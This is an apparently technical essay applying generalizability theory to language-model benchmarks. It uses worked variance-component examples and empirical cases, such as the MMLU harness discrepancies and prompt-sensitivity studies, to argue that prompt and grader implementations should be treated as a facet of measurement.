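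The square root of each variance component is a standard deviation in score units. Models' universe scores therefore have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, implementations typically shift all scores by about 6 points, and the interaction between a model and an implementation is typically about 8 points. The last row includes both the three-way interaction and random variation because each model answers each item only once under each implementation. Repeated runs would separate the two.

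### Relative and absolute error

A benchmark score is an average over many items and sometimes several implementations. Averaging *n* independent effects divides their variance by *n*. In a planned design with *n*′<sub>i</sub> items and *n*′<sub>h</sub> implementations, the evaluator therefore divides each variance component by *n*′<sub>i</sub> if its subscript contains *i* and by *n*′<sub>h</sub> if it contains *h*. The variance between models stays at 0.020, since testing more items doesn't make the models more alike.

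Absolute error is the difference between a model's observed score and its universe score, μ + ν<sub>m</sub>. Subtracting one from the other leaves all six of the remaining effects, so the variance of the absolute error is

σ²(Δ) = σ²<sub>i</sub>/*n*′<sub>i</sub> + σ²<sub>h</sub>/*n*′<sub>h</sub> + σ²<sub>mi</sub>/*n*′<sub>i</sub> + σ²<sub>mh</sub>/*n*′<sub>h</sub> + σ²<sub>ih</sub>/(*n*′<sub>i</sub>*n*′<sub>h</sub>) + σ²<sub>mih,e</sub>/(*n*′<sub>i</sub>*n*′<sub>h</sub>).

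Relative error matters when the evaluator only wants to compare models with one another. If two models answer the same items under the same implementations, subtracting one score from the other removes ν<sub>i</sub>, ν<sub>h</sub> and ν<sub>ih</sub>, which affect both models equally. As the table of three invented models showed earlier, a shift common to all models leaves their order alone, while an interaction can reverse it. The error that remains comes from the interactions with *m*, so the variance of the relative error is

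σ²(δ) = σ²<sub>mi</sub>/*n*′<sub>i</sub> + σ²<sub>mh</sub>/*n*′<sub>h</sub> + σ²<sub>mih,e</sub>/(*n*′<sub>i</sub>*n*′<sub>h</sub>).

Two coefficients compare these errors with the variance between models. The generalizability coefficient is for rankings, and the dependability coefficient is for claims about the level of a score:

Eρ² = σ²<sub>m</sub> / [σ²<sub>m</sub> + σ²(δ)]

Φ = σ²<sub>m</sub> / [σ²<sub>m</sub> + σ²(Δ)]

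The table works out both for two designs that need the same number of calls to each model.

| | 500 items, 1 implementation | 125 items, 4 implementations |
|---|---|---|
| Model × item | 0.00006 | 0.00024 |
| Model × implementation | 0.00600 | 0.00150 |
| Residual | 0.00018 | 0.00018 |
| **Relative error** | **0.00624** | **0.00192** |
| Item | 0.00012 | 0.00048 |
| Implementation | 0.00400 | 0.00100 |
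| Item × implementation | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| **Absolute error** | **0.01038** | **0.00342** |
| **Eρ²** | **0.76** | **0.91** |
| **Φ** | **0.66** | **0.85** |

Brennan notes that Eρ² is roughly the expected correlation between scores on two randomly chosen versions of the test. If two evaluators each drew 500 new items and one implementation and tested the same models, their scores would correlate at about 0.76. The interaction between models and implementations makes up less than 3% of the variance in single answers, but it accounts for 96% of the relative error in the 500-item design because averaging over items doesn't reduce it.

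The usual margin of error leaves out variance from the implementation. In the 500-item design, it would include only the 0.00038 of absolute error variance that comes from items and chance in individual answers, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points. With all sources of absolute error included, the standard error is about 10 points.

Main effects cancel in a comparison only if the models share the same conditions. Suppose each developer tests its own model on the same 500 items but with a different implementation of the benchmark. A lenient implementation then helps only one model, and σ²<sub>h</sub> becomes part of the relative error, which rises to 0.01026. The coefficient for ranking the published scores falls from 0.76 to 0.66.

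Some decisions depend on a cut-off, such as requiring a model to score 90%. Brennan describes a version of Φ for these decisions, which adds the squared distance between the average score and the cut-off to the top and bottom of the fraction. With an average score of 67% and one implementation, this coefficient is 0.88 for a cut-off of 90% and 0.66 for a cut-off of 67%. It is higher for the 90% cut-off because scores tend to be further from it, so errors are less likely to change the decision. Shavelson and Webb warn that the coefficient can be positive even when the objects don't differ. They consider it more useful to estimate how often the test would wrongly pass or fail someone, since one mistake may be more serious than the other.

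### Choosing a better design

The Spearman–Brown formula from classical test theory predicts how reliability improves when a test gets longer. It predicts that doubling the 500 items would raise reliability from 0.76 to 0.86. The variance components give an Eρ² of only 0.77, whether the number of items is doubled or unlimited. Brennan's module explains that the formula halves the whole error, whereas extra items reduce only the parts of the error that involve items. Running the same 500 items many more times would not help either, because Eρ² would still round to 0.77 even if the residual disappeared completely.

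The evaluator can do better by spreading the calls over more implementations, up to a point. All the designs below use 500 calls per model.

| Items | Implementations | Eρ² | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 250 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 125 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 25 | 20 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The best ratio of items to implementations for ranking is σ²<sub>mi</sub>/σ²<sub>mh</sub>. Here it is 5, which gives the design with 50 items. Shavelson and Webb report a similar rule from a 1973 study by Woodward and Joe. The calculation assumes that all calls cost the same and that any 50 items represent the construct as well as any others. A benchmark that has to cover algebra, geometry and probability may need more items than the formula gives.

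A nested design can keep all 500 items. The evaluator randomly divides them into four groups of 125 and runs each group under a different implementation, so every model answers every item once. Eρ² is then 0.92 and Φ is 0.87, slightly higher than for the crossed design with 125 items, because using more items reduces the error from items. These data alone would not show whether a group's low scores came from hard items or from how those items interacted with the prompt, so this design works best after a crossed G study.

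A narrow range of ability lowers these coefficients, just as it lowers correlations. Suppose the variance among the leading models is only 0.002, a standard deviation of 4.5 points, and the other components stay the same. With 500 items and one implementation, Eρ² falls from 0.76 to 0.24, although the test is no less precise. Brennan therefore recommends reporting the error variances alongside the coefficients.

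Precision can also differ between strong and weak models. Stanford AIMS Lab shows this with a statistical model of right and wrong answers, in which an item's information about a test-taker's ability is *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of a correct answer. An item a model has an even chance of answering correctly contributes 0.25, and one it answers correctly 95% of the time contributes about 0.05. A benchmark can therefore have high overall reliability and still barely separate the strongest models.

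### What a single implementation hides

An evaluator who has run only one implementation can't estimate σ²<sub>mh</sub>, and the ordinary analysis doesn't reveal the problem. Each model's score contains both its general level and its reaction to that implementation. The analysis counts both as variance between models, which therefore appears to be 0.020 + 0.006 = 0.026. The apparent error includes only what varies between items, so it is 0.120/500 = 0.00024. The resulting coefficient is 0.99 instead of 0.76.

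Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one". The implementation is then a hidden facet, like the leaderboard's single harness. A larger sample doesn't help. Neither does averaging repeated studies that each use a different single condition, because each study has the same flaw. Brennan's example is an organisation that claims its essay scoring is reliable because two raters agree closely on one essay topic after another. Their agreement doesn't show whether the same students would do well on a different topic. The same problem arises when a single automated program scores the essays.

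The figure of 0.99 is correct for a narrower claim about only the implementation used, because a model's reaction to that implementation is then part of what the test is meant to measure. To support a claim about other implementations too, an evaluator can run a smaller extra study with at least two implementations and estimate the missing variance component.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates the difference with simulated data about language models as graders. The objects of measurement are 120 requests written by learners of English, and the facets are four prompts, three grading models and five repeated runs. Repeated runs of the same prompt and model had a median agreement of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the generalizability coefficient for a single run was only 0.74 when scores had to generalize across prompts and grading models as well as runs. Using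 five runs of one prompt and model raised it to 0.78, while using four runs spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

Varying every facet does not remove an error that all the conditions share. Kishore built a preference for long answers into all the simulated graders. This bias increased the variance between the learners' universe scores, so it counted as signal and inflated the coefficients. Kishore could see the bias only when he compared the grades with human ones and found that the difference grew with answer length.

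### Estimating the components

The oldest method of estimation starts from mean squares. A mean square measures how much the averages for one effect vary in the data, adjusted for the number of observations and the number of conditions. Its expected value is a known sum of components. In a crossed G study with *n*<sub>i</sub> items and *n*<sub>h</sub> implementations, for example,

E[MS(mh)] = σ²<sub>mih,e</sub> + *n*<sub>i</sub>σ²<sub>mh</sub>

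E[MS(m)] = σ²<sub>mih,e</sub> + *n*<sub>i</sub>σ²<sub>mh</sub> + *n*<sub>h</sub>σ²<sub>mi</sub> + *n*<sub>i</sub>*n*<sub>h</sub>σ²<sub>m</sub>.

The evaluator puts the observed mean squares in place of the expected ones and solves for the components. Suppose 30 models answer 100 items under four implementations, and the mean squares are 8.81 for models, 0.21 for model × item, 0.69 for model × implementation and 0.09 for the residual. Then

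σ²<sub>mh</sub> = (0.69 − 0.09)/100 = 0.006

σ²<sub>m</sub> = (8.81 − 0.21 − 0.69 + 0.09)/400 = 0.020.

Because the method works by subtraction, it can produce a negative estimate, although a true variance can't be negative. If the mean square for model × implementation had been 0.08, the estimate of σ²<sub>mh</sub> would have been −0.0001. This can happen by chance when the true component is small, or because the statistical model is wrong. Cronbach and colleagues suggested replacing a negative estimate with zero and using that zero in the remaining calculations. Shavelson and Webb call this reasonable but point out that it biases the estimates. A zero obtained this way is weak evidence that implementations have no effect on rankings.

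When some data are missing, for instance because a task crashed for some models, the simple equations for mean squares no longer hold. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) handles missing data better. It finds the variance components that make the observed pattern of differences most probable, correcting for having estimated the overall average from the same data. Standard software runs REML and keeps the estimates from going below zero. In Kishore's complete dataset, REML and mean squares agreed to three decimal places. Deleting 3% of the scores at random changed no REML estimate by more than 0.001.

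Both methods treat scores as points on an evenly spaced scale, which is a rough approximation for answers that are either right or wrong. A logistic model works with the probability *P* of a right answer instead. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a version for test-takers and items, which extends to implementations as follows:

log[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = μ + ν<sub>m</sub> + ν<sub>i</sub> + ν<sub>h</sub> + ν<sub>mi</sub> + ν<sub>mh</sub> + ν<sub>ih</sub> + ν<sub>mih</sub>.

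Each kind of effect has its own variance, as before, but chance in the individual answer is no longer one of the terms. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different values of each variance are before seeing the data. Updating it with the data gives a range of plausible values for each component, none of them negative. A shortcut called empirical Bayes gives only the values that best explain the data, without a range. With a single answer in each cell, neither method can reliably separate a three-way interaction from chance, so repeated runs are needed.

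The logistic components are on the log-odds scale, so the evaluator can't use them directly in the formulas for percentage scores. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a model's score from 50% to 62%, but from 95% only to 97%. A change of prompt that helps both models equally in log-odds therefore narrows the gap between them in percentage points, and would count as an interaction on the percentage scale. To plan a benchmark that reports percentages, the evaluator can simulate scores from the fitted model and calculate the coefficients from those.

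None of these methods can extract much information from two or three conditions. Shavelson and Webb give a formula for the sampling variance of an estimate based on mean squares:

Var(σ̂²) = (2/*c*²) Σ (EMS²/df),

where *c* is the number that the evaluator divides by when solving for the component, and the sum runs over the mean squares involved. EMS is a mean square's expected value and df its degrees of freedom, which for implementations is one less than their number. The table applies the formula to the 30 models and 100 items above.

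| Implementations in the G study | Standard error of σ²<sub>h</sub> (true value 0.004) | Standard error of σ²<sub>mh</sub> (true value 0.006) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0061 | 0.0018 |
| 3 | 0.0043 | 0.0013 |
| 4 | 0.0035 | 0.0010 |
| 8 | 0.0023 | 0.0007 |

With two or three implementations, the standard error of σ²<sub>h</sub> is larger than the component itself, so the resulting Φ is very unreliable. The interaction is easier to estimate because each of the 30 models provides some evidence about it. But the formula assumes that those models are independent, which overstates the precision if many come from the same family. It also assumes that the implementations are a fair sample of the universe. If the evaluator picks two nearly identical prompts, the estimate will look precise but be too small for prompts in general.

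In simulations published in 1978 and reported by Shavelson and Webb, Smith found that a facet needed at least eight conditions for stable estimates, and that estimates of universe-score variance had large errors with fewer than 800 observations in total. Kishore used three grading models and estimated the variance in their severity at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The upper limit corresponds to a standard deviation of about two points on a 0-to-5 scale.

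Kishore recommends writing six to ten paraphrases of a prompt, which takes little effort, and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent. When adding conditions is harder, Kishore suggests reporting the intervals, using Bayesian estimation, or treating the facet as fixed and limiting the claim to the conditions tested.

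## Why the evaluator's implementation counts as a facet

An evaluator who has tested only one implementation can always limit the conclusion to that implementation, but few people who cite benchmark scores do so. They say that model A reasons better than model B. The case for treating the implementation as a facet starts from what such a claim leaves out:

1. The claim mentions two models and an ability. It doesn't name a prompt, an answer format or a grader.
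2. It therefore covers every implementation that the person making it would accept as a fair test of reasoning. To find out which those are, imagine that someone reruns the benchmark with another sensible prompt and B wins. If the claimant would count that result as evidence against the claim, the claim covers the other prompt too.
3. The evaluator could have used any of these implementations, so they are conditions of measurement, and a set of similar conditions is a facet.
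4. A study with one implementation holds this facet at one level, so it has a hidden facet.

A critic is most likely to dispute step 2, because generalizability theory lets the investigator decide which conditions are acceptable. But a developer who publishes a score without its prompt doesn't tell readers what those conditions are, and readers will probably assume the score holds for whatever prompt they plan to use.

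School testing provides a precedent. Researchers had usually treated tasks, raters and occasions as sources of unreliability. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) added the method of measurement as another facet, made up of all the methods a decision maker would accept as equally good evidence of student achievement. The approach comes from Kane's *A Sampling Model for Validity* (1982), which defines an attribute by a universe of observations and treats validity as how accurately a score estimates the average over that universe.

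### What a hidden facet costs

With the invented variance components used earlier, 500 items and one implementation give a coefficient of 0.99 if the analysis leaves out the implementation, and 0.76 if the claim covers all acceptable implementations. The total variance is the same in both cases. The coefficients differ only because the first analysis counts the variance from the interaction between models and implementations, 0.006, as signal, while the second counts it as error. This raises the error variance from 0.00024 to 0.00624.

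Suppose A scores 5 points higher than B. The error variance of a difference between two scores is twice that of a single score, so the analysis of one implementation gives a standard error of √(2 × 0.00024), or 2.2 points. If the two models were equally good and the errors followed a normal distribution, a gap of at least 5 points would appear in about 2% of comparisons, so most researchers would call the lead statistically significant. Including the interaction raises the standard error to √(2 × 0.00624), or 11.2 points, and equally good models would then differ by at least 5 points in about 65% of comparisons.

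Real interactions may not be this large. If the model × implementation component were 0.0006 instead of 0.006, the coefficient for the broad claim would be 0.96, and one implementation would do nearly as well as several. But an evaluator with data from only one implementation can't tell how large the component is.

Shavelson and colleagues found a hidden facet, the testing occasion, in their own data: much of the apparent difference between tasks was inconsistency from one sitting to the next. In a study of 50 students that had no facet for occasions, the student × task interaction accounted for 82% of the variance in scores, which suggested that students were good at some science tasks and bad at others. The researchers calculated that a reliable score would need about 23 tasks. In a smaller study, 26 students did two tasks in May and again in October. The student × task interaction then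 accounted for 32% of the variance, and the student × task × occasion interaction for 59%.

The group returned to the problem in *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, after Cronbach, Linn, Brennan and Haertel pointed out in 1997 that tests given on a single occasion confound tasks with occasions. The estimates from 26 students and two tasks are rough, but the source of the error affects what a tester should do. Repeating the same tasks on other days reduces error from inconsistent performance, but not error from students' stable strengths and weaknesses in particular tasks.

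### Convergent evidence as generalizability over methods

When methods are part of the universe of generalization, asking whether they agree is the same kind of question as asking whether scores would hold for new items. Woehr, Putka and Bowler (2012) used this idea to connect Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix with generalizability theory in *An examination of G-theory methods for modeling multitrait-multimethod data*. According to *Clarifying the Scope of Generalizability Theory for Multifaceted Assessment*, by Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, Woehr and colleagues showed that the theory's variance components have counterparts in the matrix.

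The earlier invented matrix, in which 200 models were tested on mathematics and medicine by multiple choice and free response, illustrates the correspondence. The models are the objects of measurement, and constructs and methods are two facets. Each correlation between two scores then comes from the components they share.

| Component | What it captures | Which correlations include it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
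| Model | Some models are better overall | All of them | 0.375 |
| Model × construct | A model is better at mathematics than at medicine, relative to other models | Those between scores for the same construct | 0.200 |
| Model × method | A model is better at multiple choice than at free response, relative to other models | Those between scores from the same method | 0.350 |
| Residual | Everything else | None | 0.075 |

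Scores that share neither construct nor method correlate at 0.375 on average, which is the model component. Scores that share only the construct correlate at 0.575, so the model × construct component is 0.575 − 0.375 = 0.200. Scores that share only the method correlate at 0.725, so the model × method component is 0.725 − 0.375 = 0.350. The remaining 0.075 is consistent with the matrix's average reliability of 0.925.

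Campbell and Fiske's criteria can be stated in terms of these components. Convergent evidence is the sum of the model and model × construct components, 0.575, which is also the generalizability coefficient for measuring one construct by one method and generalizing to other methods. Their second criterion requires the model × construct component to be above zero. Their third requires it to exceed the model × method component, which it doesn't here (0.200 against 0.350). The components don't remove the earlier ambiguity, because anything both methods share, such as a system prompt, ends up in the model component.

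Psychologists have tended to present variance components as evidence of reliability and factor models as evidence of validity. Jackson and colleagues tested whether the mathematics justifies this habit by analysing the ratings of 214 managers at an assessment centre both ways. The two approaches gave comparable effects, coefficients and scores. Jackson and colleagues conclude that generalizability theory can address the structure of a test as well as its reliability. Cronbach and colleagues had written in 1963 that the theories of reliability and validity "coalesce" in this framework.

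In the school study, Shavelson and colleagues tested convergence with 186 students, who each did two science tasks. In one, students used batteries, bulbs and wires to work out what was inside six closed boxes. In the other, they investigated which environments sow bugs prefer. The researchers measured performance on each task by four methods: an expert watching the student, the student's laboratory notebook, a computer simulation, and short-answer questions.

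| Source | Variance component | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.84 | 19% |
| Task | 0.70 | 16% |
| Method | 0.70 | 16% |
| Student × task | 0.70 | 16% |
| Student × method | 0.14 | 3% |
| Task × method | 0.12 | 3% |
| Residual | 1.30 | 29% |

The coefficient for one method and two tasks is

0.84 / (0.84 + 0.70/2 + 0.14 + 1.30/2) = 0.42.

Shavelson and colleagues conclude that the methods do not converge, but their variance components suggest that this conclusion needs qualifying. Very little of the variance comes from individual students doing better with one method on both tasks. Much of the error comes from having only two tasks, and with ten tasks the same components would give a coefficient of 0.71. The choice of method matters more for average scores, which were 3.90 out of six in the simulation and 1.85 on the short-answer questions.

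The correlations behind the 0.42 average also varied widely between pairs of methods. Notebook scores correlated with expert observation at 0.84 on the electrical task and 0.71 on the sow bug task, but both methods correlated only moderately to weakly with the simulation and the short answers. The researchers accepted only notebooks as a reasonable substitute for observation.

These differences partly support the objection that implementations are not a random sample of anything. The four methods were not randomly selected, and a study with another set might have produced a very different average. The same problem arises when an evaluator tries three prompts that happen to be on hand. Prompts chosen to expose a weakness could make the estimated interaction too large, and near-identical prompts make it too small.

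The objection weakens the figure of 0.76 more than it weakens the argument. Two acceptable implementations that rank A and B in opposite orders are enough reason to doubt that A reasons better than B, however someone found them. Random sampling matters for a figure like 0.76 because the figure describes what would happen on average over the whole universe of acceptable implementations. An evaluator who wants such a figure can list acceptable templates, example sets and answer instructions, and draw combinations at random.

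### Which changes preserve the construct

A list of acceptable implementations needs a rule for what goes on it. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on LLM judges, makes a suitable distinction. An edit to an item is construct-preserving if the correct verdict stays the same, and construct-changing otherwise. The judges in the paper had to decide whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Suppose a study supports the claim that a method may improve performance in one river basin. Rewriting the claim in a different style preserves the correct verdict, while replacing "this basin" with "all basins" changes it.

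The size of an edit doesn't show whether it changes the correct verdict. Adding a two-word quantifier can change the verdict, while rewriting a whole paragraph may not. The criterion matters too, since making the style more formal doesn't affect whether a claim is too strong but does matter if the judge is supposed to rate tone. Chen and colleagues had human annotators decide which edits changed the correct verdict, because relying on a model's opinion would have made the test circular.

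We can apply the distinction to implementations by asking what claim a right answer supports. A change to the implementation preserves the construct if that claim stays the same.

| Change of implementation | Preserves the construct if the claim is about | Changes the construct if the claim is about |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the instructions | Solving mathematics problems | Following one company's standard instructions |
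| Allow web searches | Producing accurate legal memos | Knowing the law from memory |
| Raise the answer limit from 5 tokens to 5,000 | Solving a problem by any means | Solving it without written reasoning |
| Remove the lettered options | Knowing a fact | Recognising the fact among alternatives |

For a given claim, the facet consists of the implementation changes that preserve the construct. Averaging over changes that alter the construct would combine two abilities in one score, so the evaluator should report those results separately.

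An evaluator needs to respond to relevant changes as well as give stable scores across construct-preserving ones. Chen and colleagues measured how often judges kept a verdict when they should have (invariance) and how often they changed it when they should have (sensitivity). They asked each judge for a graded score and set the cut-off between verdicts themselves, so they could compare judges at similar levels of invariance. Across seven judges and four subject areas, invariance was 0.945 but sensitivity was only 0.319, meaning the judges missed most of the edits that should have changed their verdicts.

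An average of invariance and sensitivity cannot replace the two separate figures. A judge that always gives the same verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while a judge that reverses its verdict after any edit has an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Both average 0.5, although neither judge uses the content of the claim.

A high generalizability coefficient over prompts has the same limitation as high invariance. Models could rank in the same order under every paraphrase because some have memorised more of the benchmark than others. An evaluator could check for this by changing a number in each mathematics problem so that the correct answer changes. A model that relies on memory may repeat the old answer instead of working out the new one.

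### Bugs and deployed systems

Some implementations fall outside the universe because nobody who understood them would accept the result. One example is the CORE-Bench grader that rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". If an evaluator averages over four graders, and one of them wrongly rejects a fifth of a model's answers, the model's score is 5 points too low. Although adding graders reduces this error, repairing the faulty one removes it. If the mistake affects some models more than others, it also inflates the estimated interaction between models and graders, which makes the benchmark look less dependable than it would be after the repair.

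Evaluators could use "bug" as an excuse to drop any implementation that makes a favoured model look bad. They can guard against this by judging whether there is a bug from the code and a sample of answers, without knowing which model wrote them. If a reader who knows the subject would mark an answer correct, and the prompt never asked for the format that the scoring script requires, the script is at fault. If the prompt stated the format and the model didn't follow it, the failure should lower a mathematics score only if the score is also claimed to measure instruction following.

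For a deployed system, part of the implementation belongs to the object of measurement. Suppose a hospital compares finished products, each a model with its vendor's prompt and tools. If one product scores higher because its prompt is better, the hospital will benefit from that prompt, so the difference is signal.

The same scores can therefore be excellent evidence about products and much weaker evidence about models. If all the implementation variance in the invented example comes from parts that vendors supply, the variance between products is 0.030, of which 0.020 comes from models, 0.004 from implementations and 0.006 from their interaction. With 500 shared items, the error variance is 0.00026 and the coefficient for ranking products is 0.99. The coefficient for ranking the underlying models from these scores is 0.66, as calculated earlier for developers who each use their own implementation.

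The benchmark's grader and extraction script stay with the evaluator rather than becoming part of the product, so they remain conditions of measurement. The way users phrase their requests also remains a condition of measurement, because the hospital's staff will not all use the kind of wording found in the benchmark. If the vendor revises its prompt every month and the hospital signs a contract for a year, the prompt becomes a facet again, because the hospital's decision has to hold for versions that don't exist yet.

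### The trouble with standardizing

A simpler remedy would be for everyone to use one standard harness. In the invented example, sharing an implementation raises the coefficient for ranking models from 0.66 to 0.76.

However, it would not remove the interaction. Kane (1982) analyses this difficulty as the reliability-validity paradox. Standardizing a procedure makes its results more consistent but can leave them no more accurate, or even less accurate, as measures of the broader attribute. Fixing a condition turns an error that varied between measurements into one that is the same every time. The next table compares two laboratories that test the same models, each with 500 new items. The laboratories either each choose an implementation at random or both use a standard one that is no better or worse than the rest.

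| Correlation | Each laboratory chooses an implementation | Both use the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two laboratories' scores | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Between one laboratory's scores and the universe scores | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Between the laboratories' average and the universe scores | 0.93 | 0.88 |

When the two laboratories use the same implementation, their results agree almost perfectly, but neither laboratory estimates more accurately how the models perform across acceptable implementations. Combining their results also helps less, because both share the same error. When the laboratories choose their own implementations, their disagreement at least shows that there is a problem.

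Brennan shows the other side of the paradox with a test of writing ability that uses three essay prompts and two raters. The generalizability coefficient is 0.74 if the investigator wants to generalize to other prompts, and 0.88 if every future version of the test will use the same three. Both analyses use the same essays and ratings, but the second coefficient is higher because the claim is narrower. The investigator can no longer say how the same people would do with different prompts.

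Test designers are also tempted to make items more alike so that scores vary less between them. For science tasks, Shavelson and colleagues suggest keeping the tasks varied and using more of them, because more similar tasks might no longer represent the variety in the subject. It also isn't clear that similarity would have reduced the variation much, because students' results varied considerably even among the six boxes of the electrical task.

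Evaluators can apply this solution to harnesses by standardizing a set of implementations instead of one. If the standard specifies ten prompts and 50 items for each model, the coefficient calculated from the invented components is 0.94, compared with 0.76 for a single prompt and the same 500 calls. Everyone still runs the same procedure, so the results remain comparable. Developers would also find it harder to tune their models to a varied set than to one published prompt.

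### Best and typical performance

Another objection is that an average over prompts is the wrong target. If a model solves a problem with a good prompt, it can evidently solve the problem, even if it fails with a mediocre one. On this view, a capability is what a model can do under the best elicitation, meaning the prompt, tools and settings that produce its best performance.

The psychologist Cronbach drew a similar distinction between tests of maximum performance, in which people try to do as well as they can, and tests of typical performance, which examine what they usually do. An arithmetic exam normally measures maximum performance, and a personality questionnaire typical performance. Models can rank differently on the two. Suppose model A scores 70%, 72% and 74% under three prompts, and model B scores 55%, 65% and 80%. A has the higher average, 72% against about 67%, but B has the higher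 maximum.

Whether to estimate maximum or typical performance depends on the claim. An evaluator needs to estimate the maximum to find out whether a model could help with a dangerous task if a determined user spent weeks on the prompts. A company that will give the model to employees untrained in writing prompts needs an estimate of typical performance.

The implementation is still a facet when the evaluator wants to measure a model's maximum score across acceptable prompts. A score from one prompt is that maximum only if no other acceptable prompt would score higher, and an evaluator can't check that without trying others. When models and prompts interact, the best prompt for model A may also differ from the best prompt for model B, so using the same prompt for both can underestimate their maximum scores by different amounts.

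The maximum also depends on how many implementations someone has tried. In the invented example, the variance in one model's scores across implementations is 0.004 + 0.006 = 0.010, a standard deviation of 10 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of several randomly chosen implementations exceeds the model's average by the following amounts.

| Implementations tried | Expected gain over the model's average |
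|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 4 | 10 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 20 | 19 points |

A developer who tries 20 prompts on its own model and one on a competitor's can therefore expect a lead of about 19 points even if the models are equally good. To compare maximum performance fairly, the evaluator should give each model the same search effort and state what the search could include, since the maximum over ten prompts is very different from the maximum after a month of further training. The evaluator should also choose the best prompt on one set of items and measure the score on another. Otherwise the prompt may win partly because it happened to suit those items, especially when there are few of them.

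## How much prompts, answer formats and graders change scores

Most of the variance components in the last two sections were invented. In studies of real models, the share of variance attributed to the prompt ranges from less than 1% to about half. Much of this disagreement arises because researchers tried different prompts, scored the answers differently, and divided up different variances.

### Three versions of one exam

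In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that its top model, LLaMA-65B, scored 49% on MMLU, although the model's developers had published a score of about 64%. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's evaluation harness, while the developers had adapted code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU. Hugging Face ran eight models through both implementations and through HELM.

| | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness, January 2023 |
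|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line that names the subject | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Question:" before the question | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Choices:" before the options | No | No | Yes |
| Solved examples | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| What the code scores | Probabilities of the letters A to D | The text the model generates | Probability of each letter followed by the full text of its option |
| What counts as the model's answer | The most probable of the four letters | Whatever the model writes | The most probable complete option |

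Suppose a model assigns the correct answer, B, a higher probability than the other three letters, but would write "Zygote" when generating an answer. The original code marks it right, while HELM marks it wrong. Under the EleutherAI harness, the result also depends on the probability the model assigns to the words of each option.

The table gives the percentage scores, with each model's rank in brackets.

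| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 (1) | 63.7 (1) | 48.8 (2) |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 (2) | 58.3 (2) | 45.7 (3) |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 (3) | 57.1 (3) | 52.7 (1) |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 (4) | 47.1 (4) | 37.7 (4) |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 (5) | 33.9 (5) | 34.2 (6) |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 (6) | 27.5 (7) | 34.0 (7) |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 (7) | 25.6 (8) | 33.3 (8) |
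| Falcon-7B | 25.4 (8) | 27.8 (6) | 35.0 (5) |

LLaMA-65B scored 15 points lower with the EleutherAI harness than with the original code, but Falcon-7B scored 10 points higher. Falcon-40B lost only 3 points and moved from third place to first. The prompts and the scoring rules changed together, so the table can't fully separate their effects. But HELM and the original code also used different prompts, and their scores never differ by more than 2.4 points. So the main cause was probably the harness's scoring of complete answer options.

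These scores can be treated as a small G study with eight models and three implementations. The interaction between models and implementations has a standard deviation of about 5 points, while the estimated variance of the implementations' average effect is zero. The generalizability coefficient for one implementation is 0.84 across all eight models but about 0.14 for the top three, whose scores are much closer together. These estimates are rough because two of the three implementations gave nearly identical results.

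Volunteers soon changed the EleutherAI harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began re-running the leaderboard. In 2024 Stanford CRFM published MMLU results with every prompt and answer, and compared them with the scores that developers had reported. The scores differed by at most 2 points for 18 of 25 models, and the largest gap was 5 points, for Claude 2.1. Google had compared Gemini Ultra's score of 90.0%, from an elaborate prompting method, with a GPT-4 score from the usual five examples. With five examples, Gemini Ultra got 83.7%, below the 86.4% reported for GPT-4. Stanford had to make an exception to its own standard for Claude 3, which answered in full sentences until the researchers added an instruction to reply with a single letter.

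### Rewording the prompt

Small changes to a prompt can also affect scores. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues varied only formatting features such as spacing, separators and capital letters. The median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points, and the largest gap was 76 points. *State of What Art?* (2024) found that paraphrasing instructions changed both scores and rankings. It recommended averaging over many prompts to measure robustness, but using each model's best prompt when choosing a model to build on.

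In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with newer models. They introduced typos, padded prompts with quotation marks or blank lines, added personas or emotional phrases, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. In human and LLM checks, 99.8% of the edits kept all the information needed to answer. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most harmful edit of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

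| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases within each group, so a typical edit lowered scores less. Few evaluators would publish a benchmark full of typos, so the first column does little to explain why two laboratories get different scores, though it matters to a company whose customers type carelessly. Paraphrasing is closer to the differences between real harnesses, and it had little effect on three of these four models. It may even have helped some of them, because GPT-4o tends to write in a standard style that is easy for models to process.

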